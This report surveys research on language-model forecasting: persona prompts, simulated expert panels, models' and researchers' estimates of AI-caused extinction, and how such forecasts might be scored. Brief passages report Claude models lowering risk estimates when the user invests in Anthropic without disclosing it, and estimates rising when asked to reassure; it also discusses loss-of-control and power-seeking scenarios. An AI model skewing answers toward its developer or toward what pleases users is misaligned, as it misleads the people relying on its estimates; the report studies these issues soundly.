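A one-sentence persona gives the model little guidance, so a second study tested a much longer prompt. The prompt explained the Brier score, told the model to start from base rates and adjust for recent news, and listed ten rules for superforecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues gave it to the same four models and to two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, on the same 100 questions.

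The long persona improved the Brier score by 0.002, again indistinguishable from zero (adjusted p = 0.985). Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the prompt combined a role with detailed instructions. To separate their effects, researchers would have to give the same instructions with and without the sentence about being a superforecaster.

In this second study, only one of the 18 alternative prompts differed significantly from the plain request, and it made forecasts worse by 0.023. That prompt, written by human superforecasters, asked the model to state odds, think of two or three related events, estimate new odds if each happened, and then settle on a final figure. Forecasts under it averaged 50%, nearly 12 percentage points higher than the 38.4% average on the same questions under a prompt that combined the two questions about base rates.

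These results may not hold for the models of late 2026. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and some have trained them specifically to forecast. If those models consider base rates without prompting, a superforecaster persona will help less. But newer models may be better at following complicated routines that earlier models followed poorly.

### Two thousand simulated economists

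Many users ask the model to answer as a subject expert instead of a superforecaster. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested this on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists each quarter about inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. They selected 2,368 descriptions of economic experts from a public collection and asked GPT-4o to answer 50 past surveys as each expert. For comparison, they ran the same prompts without any description 100 times per survey.

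The average error of the median forecast differed by about 0.01 percentage points with and without the personas, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.31). The model was about as accurate as the human panel either way.

The personas had little chance to affect accuracy in this experiment. Every prompt contained the latest economic data, a statement from the central bank and the median human forecasts from the previous survey. A model that stayed close to those medians would have done well with any persona, much as a model on ForecastBench can do well by copying the market price. For 44 of the 50 surveys, the model may also have seen the later economic figures in training.

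According to Iadisernia and Camassa, however, earlier work by Hansen and colleagues on the equivalent US survey found that forecasts became less accurate when a generic forecaster replaced the personas. Those personas used the education, jobs and affiliations of real survey participants, so they may have given the model more useful information than the descriptions from the public collection. The surveys and prompts also differed, so the two studies do not show which of these explains the conflicting results.

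### Do many personas make a crowd?

The economist personas' forecasts hardly differed from one another. For inflation in the following calendar year, the standard deviation of their forecasts was typically 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel. In a typical survey, at least half of the personas gave the same number. The gap was even wider for long-term unemployment, where the standard deviation was 0.02 points for the personas and 0.58 for the human panel.

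This limits how much averaging can help, because averaging reduces the squared error by the variance of the individual forecasts. For next year's inflation, the variance is about 0.0017 for the personas and 0.059 for the human panel, so averaging reduces the humans' squared error about 35 times as much. In the surveys up to 2023, the personas' median forecast was wrong by almost one percentage point on average, so a reduction of 0.0017 in the squared error is trivial.

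Personas that contrast more would spread the estimates further, but wouldn't necessarily improve their average. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance, then gives 75% when asked to answer as an optimist and 45% as a pessimist. The average of the two personas is still 60%, so they haven't improved the estimate. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes a spread of estimates from weakly correlated errors. Averaging is most useful when forecasters make different mistakes that partly cancel out, but personas of one model share its training data and many of its mistakes.

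Studies of repeated answers and group discussion support the same conclusion, although they did not vary personas. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that a second answer from the same model adds only a fraction of the information that an answer from an equally skilled but less similar model would. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes an experiment in which discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. It also covers work in which giving each participant different evidence led to more substantive revisions than giving everyone the same evidence.

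Someone limited to a single model would therefore probably gain more by giving each run different articles than by giving each run a different persona. A persona could still help if it changed what the model looked up. A model with access to search might find hospital data when prompted as an epidemiologist that it would miss when prompted as an economist. The macroeconomic experiment could not detect such a benefit, because every persona received the same information.

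### Panels of simulated experts on risk questions

Researchers who model AI risks have reason to want simulated experts, because their models can require thousands of estimates and few people know both AI and, for example, cybersecurity. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed using language models to replace or supplement human experts. The report recommends using language models in a structured process such as the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasons, and then revise their estimates.

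Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, built such panels from five expert personas each, using GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and three open models. They first tested the panels on quantities with known answers. They gave each panel the success rates of various AI agents on a set of hacking tasks and asked for an estimate of one agent's withheld rate. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average and correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98.

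These scores show that a panel of personas can make good estimates, but they don't show that the personas improved them. Each score is for a whole panel, and the information in the prompt clearly mattered. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation on one set of tasks fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The ranges that the panelists gave as plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks.

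For risks with no known answer, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human experts and found that they agreed on most quantities. In a study of ransomware, the simulated panels differed systematically from the humans. The researchers traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question, and the estimates became consistent once they clarified it. Two panels may therefore differ because they understood the question differently, even if their members hold similar beliefs about the risk.

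The discussion stage of a simulated panel may add little. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a project that also used five cybersecurity personas. In early experiments, neither combining their estimates nor running a second round significantly changed the quality of the results, so the researchers used only one round.

### Questions about AI and catastrophe

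On catastrophe questions, no outcome can show whether a persona has improved an estimate. Evidence from ordinary questions is only partly reassuring, because a shift too small to affect the Brier score can matter a lot when the probability is low. The short superforecaster persona moved the average forecast for the favored outcome from about 63% to 67%, equivalent to multiplying the logit by 1.3. If it had the same effect on rare events, it would lower an estimate of 10% to about 5.5% and one of 2% to about 0.6%. These figures are only illustrative, since none of these experiments tested whether the effect extends to such low probabilities.

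As of late 2026, no one seems to have run a large test of personas on catastrophe questions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the biggest survey of models' answers about human extinction from AI. It covered 241 models but used a single English prompt with no persona. Kauk leaves variations in wording, language and context to later work.

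Most of the existing evidence is about context rather than personas. In a small informal experiment, a forum user asked GPT-4o for the probability that "AI alignment", the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, would be solved before 2040. The user told the model that the audience was either a researcher or a policy-maker, and in half of the conversations added that the aim was to reassure them. The user ran each of the four versions eight times.

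The audience made little difference, but the request to reassure raised the estimate by nearly 30% (apparently percentage points). When the question was repeated within a conversation, the estimate drifted down if the conversation mentioned reassurance and up if it did not. The size of these effects is very uncertain because the experiment had only 32 initial conversations about one vaguely worded question. It also varied the model's audience rather than the role the model played. Still, it suggests that hinting at the desired answer can change the estimate more than mentioning a job title does.

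Details that should be irrelevant can also change newer models' estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. They showed a similar bias when asked whether any company would achieve artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) with language models. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias of this kind on either question.

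Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases they found as small, and they developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than other models. But the Claude models' explanations rarely mentioned the bias, so a user could not reliably detect it by reading them and would have to repeat the question with a different company name.

A persona can also represent a point of view, such as the "fast-timelines" view, held by some researchers, that AI will become extremely capable within a few years. In conversations reported in November 2026, staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said that asking a forecasting system to adopt this view does not work. In their experience, the system gives higher estimates on all AI-related questions, whether or not the view implies them. This account is informal and has no published data behind it, but it would be easy to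 test. A system could estimate the chance that AI will prove a certain conjecture before 2028 and the chance that mathematicians will prove it first without AI. A fast-timelines view should usually raise the first estimate and lower the second, so if both rise, the persona has only inflated the system's estimates.

Tests of these personas need repeated runs, because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Kauk asked each model the extinction question five times at every reasoning setting it offered. About 54% of the variation in single answers came from stable differences between models and settings, and the rest came from differences between runs. A researcher who asked once as a superforecaster and once as an AI expert could easily mistake differences between runs for an effect of the persona.

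Even a consistent difference between the two personas might come from memorized estimates. Superforecasters and AI experts have published very different estimates of extinction risk, which may be in the training data. A model asked to answer as a superforecaster could repeat that group's published figure without reasoning as a superforecaster would. Researchers could check this by asking about risks for which neither group has published an estimate.

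## What probabilities do models and people give to catastrophe?

Many people who work on AI use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some mean human extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out.

Two estimates can be compared directly only if they cover the same period as well as the same outcome. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, it would reach about 54% by 2100. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2100 is therefore much less alarmed than Hubinger, although the two numbers look alike.

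### What 241 models answered

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked general-purpose models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came from a survey of AI researchers and set no time limit. The models could not search the web. Each also gave a 90% confidence interval for the probability, chose the most likely cause from four options, and wrote a short explanation. The experiment took 3,330 calls and cost about $35.

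At their default settings, the 241 models Kauk analyzed gave a median estimate of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 had a lower median, 5%, but a higher mean, 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%.

The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. Part of this difference arises because each model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures suggest that this effect is small, since single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points.

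Stable differences between models and settings account for 85% of the variation in the five-run averages. A second survey of the same models would therefore probably produce similar numbers, whether or not they are accurate.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate was 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens and 13.2% at $16, a doubling of the odds. Kauk treats price as a rough measure of capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates.

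The results for release date count against that reading. Newer models are usually more capable at the same price, but their estimates were not clearly higher. The odds that models gave rose by 6% for each later year of release, with a 95% interval from an 8% fall to a 22% rise. Newer models did agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points in their estimates, compared with 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026.

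Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but it widened the ranges around them. Compared with medium effort, the upper end of the range was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort and 1.5 points lower without reasoning. Nobody could check these ranges against the outcome, because even if the catastrophe happened, its earlier probability would still be unknown.

In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. They named competition between companies or countries in another 10%, and hardly ever named accidents within organizations or deliberate misuse. All five runs named the same cause in only 72% of the combinations of model and setting, so the choice was less stable than the overall percentages suggest. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but the differences among all regions were not statistically significant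 in a joint test (p = 0.069).

### How the wording affects researchers' answers

The human answers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part, and they may have been more or less worried than the rest.

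Each researcher received one of three versions of the extinction question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, but researchers gave it a higher median probability (10% versus 5%) and a higher mean (19.4% versus 16.2%). With 661 respondents to the specific version and 1,321 to the general one, chance alone would rarely produce a gap in means that large. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

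The third version added a 100-year limit, but the median was still 5% and the mean fell only to 14.4%. Perhaps the researchers expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

A change of format can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw examples of very unlikely events with their odds. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that even a much smaller effect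 could change the estimates by a factor of a thousand.

Kauk used only one prompt, so the survey can't show how much language models' estimates depend on the format. Kauk asked for a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as the models needed, but gave no examples of small probabilities. The whole survey cost $35, so it would be easy to test the effect of format by repeating it with odds and a few such examples.

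The researchers' disagreement also seems to reflect different ideas of what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster expected AI to remain a tool that its users can switch off, while those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried participants also knew the least about AI safety research. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. Only 10% of those contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, so the sizes of the clusters are unreliable.

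If researchers hold two opposed views, an average estimate can misrepresent both. Suppose half of them think the risk is 1% and the other half think it is 19%. The average is 10%, which none of them believes. A model that has learned from the writing of both sides could still answer 10%.

### Why the models' agreement is weak evidence

The models probably repeat, at least in part, what people have written about AI risk. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations contained words such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". This measure is imprecise, since an explanation can mention researchers without relying on their estimates, and models may use polls they don't mention. But the 10% figure was easy to find in the published literature. It was the researchers' median for loss of control, the cause most models chose, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gave the same figure for an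 existential catastrophe from AI by 2120.

Agreement between forecasters is good evidence when they make their errors independently. If 241 people copied the weight of an ox from the same label, they would agree whether or not the label was correct.

The effect of partly shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

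Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent estimates is about two. Nobody can measure the actual correlation on this question, because that would require knowing the size of the errors. But the correlation is unlikely to be near zero, because the models share so much training data.

Grace and colleagues observe that when respondents give very different answers, only some of them can be close to the truth. The models' agreement doesn't imply that they are accurate, because they could all be wrong in the same direction.

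Kauk also suggests that newer models may increasingly understand their own abilities and base their estimates partly on that knowledge. Their closer agreement could reflect this, but it could also reflect a growing overlap in training data or similar training methods. Kauk proposes testing whether stated risks follow measured capabilities, and whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. The second test would be more informative, because a model trained without the polls could not be repeating them.

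### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known human estimates of catastrophic risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. They worked in teams over four stages, revising their forecasts and writing explanations to persuade each other. The Institute offered prizes for good explanations. For questions that would not resolve for decades, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

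The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes combined. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. In a post written with the Institute, Hadshar reports that the AI experts gave a median probability of 12% to a catastrophe caused by AI and 3% to extinction, while the superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The expert figures come from only about 30 people. The table compares the extinction estimates with the answers to the survey questions.

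| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10.0% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
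| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |

Only the first two rows share a question, and their answers are three years apart. The tournament's forecasts are older still, since participants made their last updates a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The two questions also differ in the outcomes they count, which matters. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left eight billion people alive, that would count under the survey question but not the tournament's. One argument participants made for low estimates was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. This is a reason to doubt extinction but not disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*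 describes a 2023 follow-up with 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The follow-up also considered broader outcomes, such as very low self-reported well-being.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, so differing definitions cannot explain the gap between their estimates. The gap also persisted through four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group substantially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

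The two groups seem to have disagreed about whether and when very powerful AI would arrive, and also about how dangerous it would be. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When participants instead supposed that AI had become "transformative", which the survey defined as world output in one year rising more than 15% above its previous peak, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 1%. These ratios are rough, because the medians are small and mostly whole numbers.

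How the Institute recruited experts may also have contributed. Readers commenting on its announcement cite figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts but 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed might have been unusually worried, so their median may not represent AI experts in general. But the superforecasters were not a random sample either, and nobody knows what a representative group of experts would have answered.

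The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave higher risk estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and pandemics. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous or safe could produce this pattern, as could shared assumptions about how well societies cope with disasters. Expertise in AI alone would not explain it. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term risk estimates, so a good short-term record does not show whether the higher or lower estimates are more credible.

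### Nuclear war, pandemics and the step to extinction

Hadshar's figures for the superforecasters also cover other threats. The last column of the table divides the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate, which gives a rough idea of how likely the superforecasters thought each kind of catastrophe was to end in extinction.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
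| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war and AI differently depending on the outcome. They considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

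The AI experts' median probability of extinction was 25% of their median probability of catastrophe, close to the superforecasters' 18%. The two groups differed much more on whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, which the experts rated nearly six times as likely. Most of the gap on extinction therefore comes from the gap on catastrophe. These percentages are ratios of medians, which can differ from the ratio a typical participant had in mind.

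The pathogen estimates are less comparable with the others. The Institute left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. It asked about both kinds of pathogen in the survey afterwards, without the months of discussion that preceded the other forecasts.

Kauk asked the models only about AI. Giving the same models the tournament's questions on nuclear war and pathogens would show whether their estimates are as close together on those risks, and whether models that give high estimates for AI also give high estimates for the other risks, as people did.

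### Estimating the steps instead of the whole

Kauk's models and most of the human respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly. Another approach is to divide the path to the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Hadshar lists an example by Joe Carlsmith, who considered the period up to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build AI systems able to plan and act strategically in the world. If so, he gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build and use them, then a 40% chance that systems that do not seek power would be much harder to build than ones that do. The last step, in which some of these systems seek power and cause very large damage (more than $1 trillion, for example), had a 65% chance. Multiplying the four gives

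0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but small differences at each step can change the result a lot. Lowering all four estimates by ten percentage points reduces the result from 14% to 6%, and raising them all by ten increases it to 25%. A list of steps can also leave out other paths to the same outcome, which would make the total too low.

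Structured risk assessments often use language models in this way. In the work on cyberattacks described earlier, researchers asked simulated experts for many specific quantities instead of one overall probability of disaster. Some of these, such as an AI agent's success rate on hacking tasks, are easier to check than others, such as how often attackers would try or how much damage they would do.

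Simulated experts are also more likely to err in the same direction at every step, because one model usually supplies all the estimates. If the model overestimates each of ten probabilities by a tenth of its true value, their product will be about 2.6 times too high. A panel of real experts could make the same mistake only if its members shared the same bias.

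## Can an estimate be checked when the catastrophe has not happened?

Suppose AI has not caused human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave this outcome a 97% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 99.6%. After nearly eighty years, the result would favor the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. Researchers would need many questions of the same kind to find out which group judges such risks better, and they do not have that many about catastrophes.

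### How many questions would a test need?

Suppose every event in a set has the same true probability p. One forecaster says p and a rival says q. On each question, the rival's Brier penalty minus the first forecaster's is

(q − o)² − (p − o)² = q² − p² − 2o(q − p)

where o is the outcome, 1 or 0 as before. Because o averages p, the expected gap is (q − p)². Only the last term varies, and its standard deviation is 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)). Over N independent questions, the average gap has a standard error of this amount divided by √N. For the expected gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for a clear result, the test needs

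N ≈ 16p(1 − p) / (q − p)²

| True probability | Rival's forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 100 |
| 5% | 1% | about 475 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 2,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 400 |

These numbers are fairly typical of forecasting research. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 ordinary questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Forecasting platforms have that many questions, but nobody can test forecasters on 100 independent occasions when humanity might have died out.

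The formula is rough when the expected number of events is small. With 100 questions and a true probability of 1%, one event will happen on average, so the result depends heavily on chance. A forecaster who says 1% gets a better Brier score than one who says 5% if fewer than three events happen. The chance of that is 92% if the true probability is 1%, but still 12% if it is 5%.

A likelihood ratio leads to a similar result when no events occur. The absence of an event on one question is 0.99/0.95 times as probable if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 5%. After n questions without an event, the ratio is (0.99/0.95)ⁿ to 1 in favor of 1%, which passes 20 to 1 at n = 73. An event on the next question would cut the ratio to about 4 to 1, because events are five times as probable at 5%. Favoring 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1 takes about 330 questions without an event.

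### Linked questions and missing observers

All these figures assume the questions are independent. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat in the 80 years after 1945. If each year had been an independent trial, this record would be about 27 times as likely with an annual risk of 1% as with one of 5%. But the same few governments, arsenals and alliances lasted through many of those years, so a single stable arrangement may explain decades without nuclear war.

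The earlier formula for the effective number of estimates also applies to questions. If the outcomes of 100 questions have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they provide as much evidence as about nine independent questions, and adding more cannot raise that number above ten. In an extreme case, 73 questions might all be about disasters that would happen if, and only if, one great-power war broke out. Seeing none of them would then favor an estimate of 1% over one of 5% by 1.04 to 1, instead of the 20 to 1 that independent questions would give.

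Extinction creates another problem, because it leaves nobody to record it. Everyone who looks back on human history finds that humanity has survived, whether the risk was 0.1% or 50% per century. Philosophers disagree about whether this survival is evidence about the risk. Some think it is no evidence, because no observer could have seen anything else. Others think it is some evidence that the risk was low, because people were then more likely to be around to look. The problem is much smaller for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, because most potential observers survive it.

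The lack of observers after extinction also undermines the scoring rule. If a forecaster can be scored only when extinction does not happen, the Brier penalty is always the square of the stated probability. Forecasters then minimize their penalty by answering zero, whatever they believe, so the score is no longer proper.

### Less extreme events of the same kind

Wars and disease outbreaks happen often enough for researchers to score forecasts of them. A forecaster who badly underestimates how often wars kill 100,000 people deserves less trust on the chance of a war that kills 100 million. But these scores barely test whether a forecaster can judge how likely a severe event is to become a catastrophe.

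A made-up example shows how uncertain that step can be. Suppose that 25 wars have each killed more than a million people, and that the chance of such a war killing more than x million follows a power law, x^(−a). If the best estimate of a is 0.7, its standard error is 0.7/√25 = 0.14, so values from about 0.42 to 0.98 fit the record. The chance that the next such war kills more than 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, is 6% if a is 0.42 and 0.14% if a is 0.98. Forecasters who disagreed this much about the worst wars could have equally good records on smaller ones.

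For AI, people also disagree about which smaller events are of the same kind as a catastrophe. A chatbot's error and a loss of control over AI may have so little in common that a good record of forecasting chatbot errors is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting a loss of control.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Questions about catastrophe usually cover decades, and few studies have tested forecasts over periods that long. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result. Researchers can avoid that wait by checking old forecasts, but Open Philanthropy found that many were too imprecise to grade.

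Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject they were asked about, and the others were well-educated generalists.

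| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
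| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but even at 25 years both groups beat the base rate, which Tetlock and colleagues calculated from the outcomes. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came mainly from discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. Their average 25-year forecast was 72% for countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% for those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over generalists.

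The evidence for the nuclear specialists' advantage is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases. Ten of these ended in a declaration, but they reflect only three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and North Korea's first test in 2006. Pakistan accounts for five of the ten. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so the study may understate what specialists could do with more time.

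The study is even less informative about very small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. They used an answer scale with steps of ten percentage points and told forecasters to round down to zero any probability they thought was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero.

In 1997, the forecasters answered one question about a catastrophe, estimating the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists averaged 11% and the generalists 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better Brier score, but that outcome was only 1.09 times as likely under their average estimate as under the generalists' (0.89/0.82). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists if a nuclear war had happened.

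They also acknowledge that the true risk might have been 5% per year and the world was lucky. At that rate, there would be about a 28% chance of 25 years passing without nuclear war. The two groups' average estimates for the next 100 years were almost the same, 40% and 42%, so someone who trusted the specialists more because of their record would have had little reason to change the long-range estimate.

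### Early indicators and conditional questions

Events that would make a catastrophe more likely may happen long before the catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk which events would change their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if it did or did not happen. In a conditional tree, each fork is one of these events and each branch leads to a revised estimate.

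A useful indicator has to be reasonably likely as well as alarming. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people skeptical of AI risk and people concerned about it whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in an interview that the skeptics gave this finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

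The skeptics' current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each answer, weighted by the probability of that answer. Their estimate would therefore fall to about 0.091% if METR found no such ability. On average, they should expect the answer to move their estimate by about 0.018 percentage points (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009), even though one of the answers would multiply it by ten.

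McCaslin and colleagues use a related measure, the value of information, to compare questions. Among those resolving by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The platforms had not chosen their questions to predict extinction, so those questions were easy to outperform. The most informative of the new questions for 2030 was whether AI systems would block many people's access to money, voting, travel or other basic freedoms, but it had only 3.55% of the maximum possible value of information.

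In the 2023 project, even the best short-term question would have closed only about one point of the 25-point gap between the two groups, according to the participants' own forecasts. Events before 2030 can't do much to settle their disagreement because much of it was about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave 30%.

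Researchers can use indicator questions to score forecasts of the events that come before a catastrophe. They can also check whether people change their minds as much as they said they would, which McCaslin and colleagues propose to do when the questions start to resolve in 2030. But researchers can't use any outcome to score the forecast probability of extinction given an indicator. A forecaster could predict every indicator correctly and still be wrong about that probability by a factor of a hundred.

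### Checking whether estimates fit together

Some errors can be found before the outcome is known, because probabilities have to obey certain rules. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. The probabilities that humanity will and will not survive until 2100 must add up to 100%. The chance of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the chance of extinction by 2050.

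Language models can break even simple rules of this kind. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models' confidences in four competing answers added up to well over 100%. Models are easier to check than people because researchers can ask each question in a separate conversation, where the model can't adjust its answer to match an earlier one.

Group medians need more care. Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to extinction from all causes by 2050. Their medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes such as asteroids add up to 0.041%. Biological threats are unlikely to explain the gap, since the superforecasters later put the probability of extinction from such threats at about 0.012% by 2100.

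The gap could come from causes that the tournament did not ask about, but it could also come from using medians. Suppose three people each give a different disaster a 3% chance and the other two zero. The median for each disaster is then zero, but the median for the total is 3%, even though each person's answers are consistent. A proper check has to compare each person's own answers.

Comparing estimates for different time horizons can also reveal hidden assumptions. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI imply that the risk rises from about 0.0015% per year between 2030 and 2050 to 0.007% per year after that. The AI experts' medians imply that it falls from 0.054% to 0.038%. Both patterns are consistent with the rules of probability, so checking for coherence can't show which is right.

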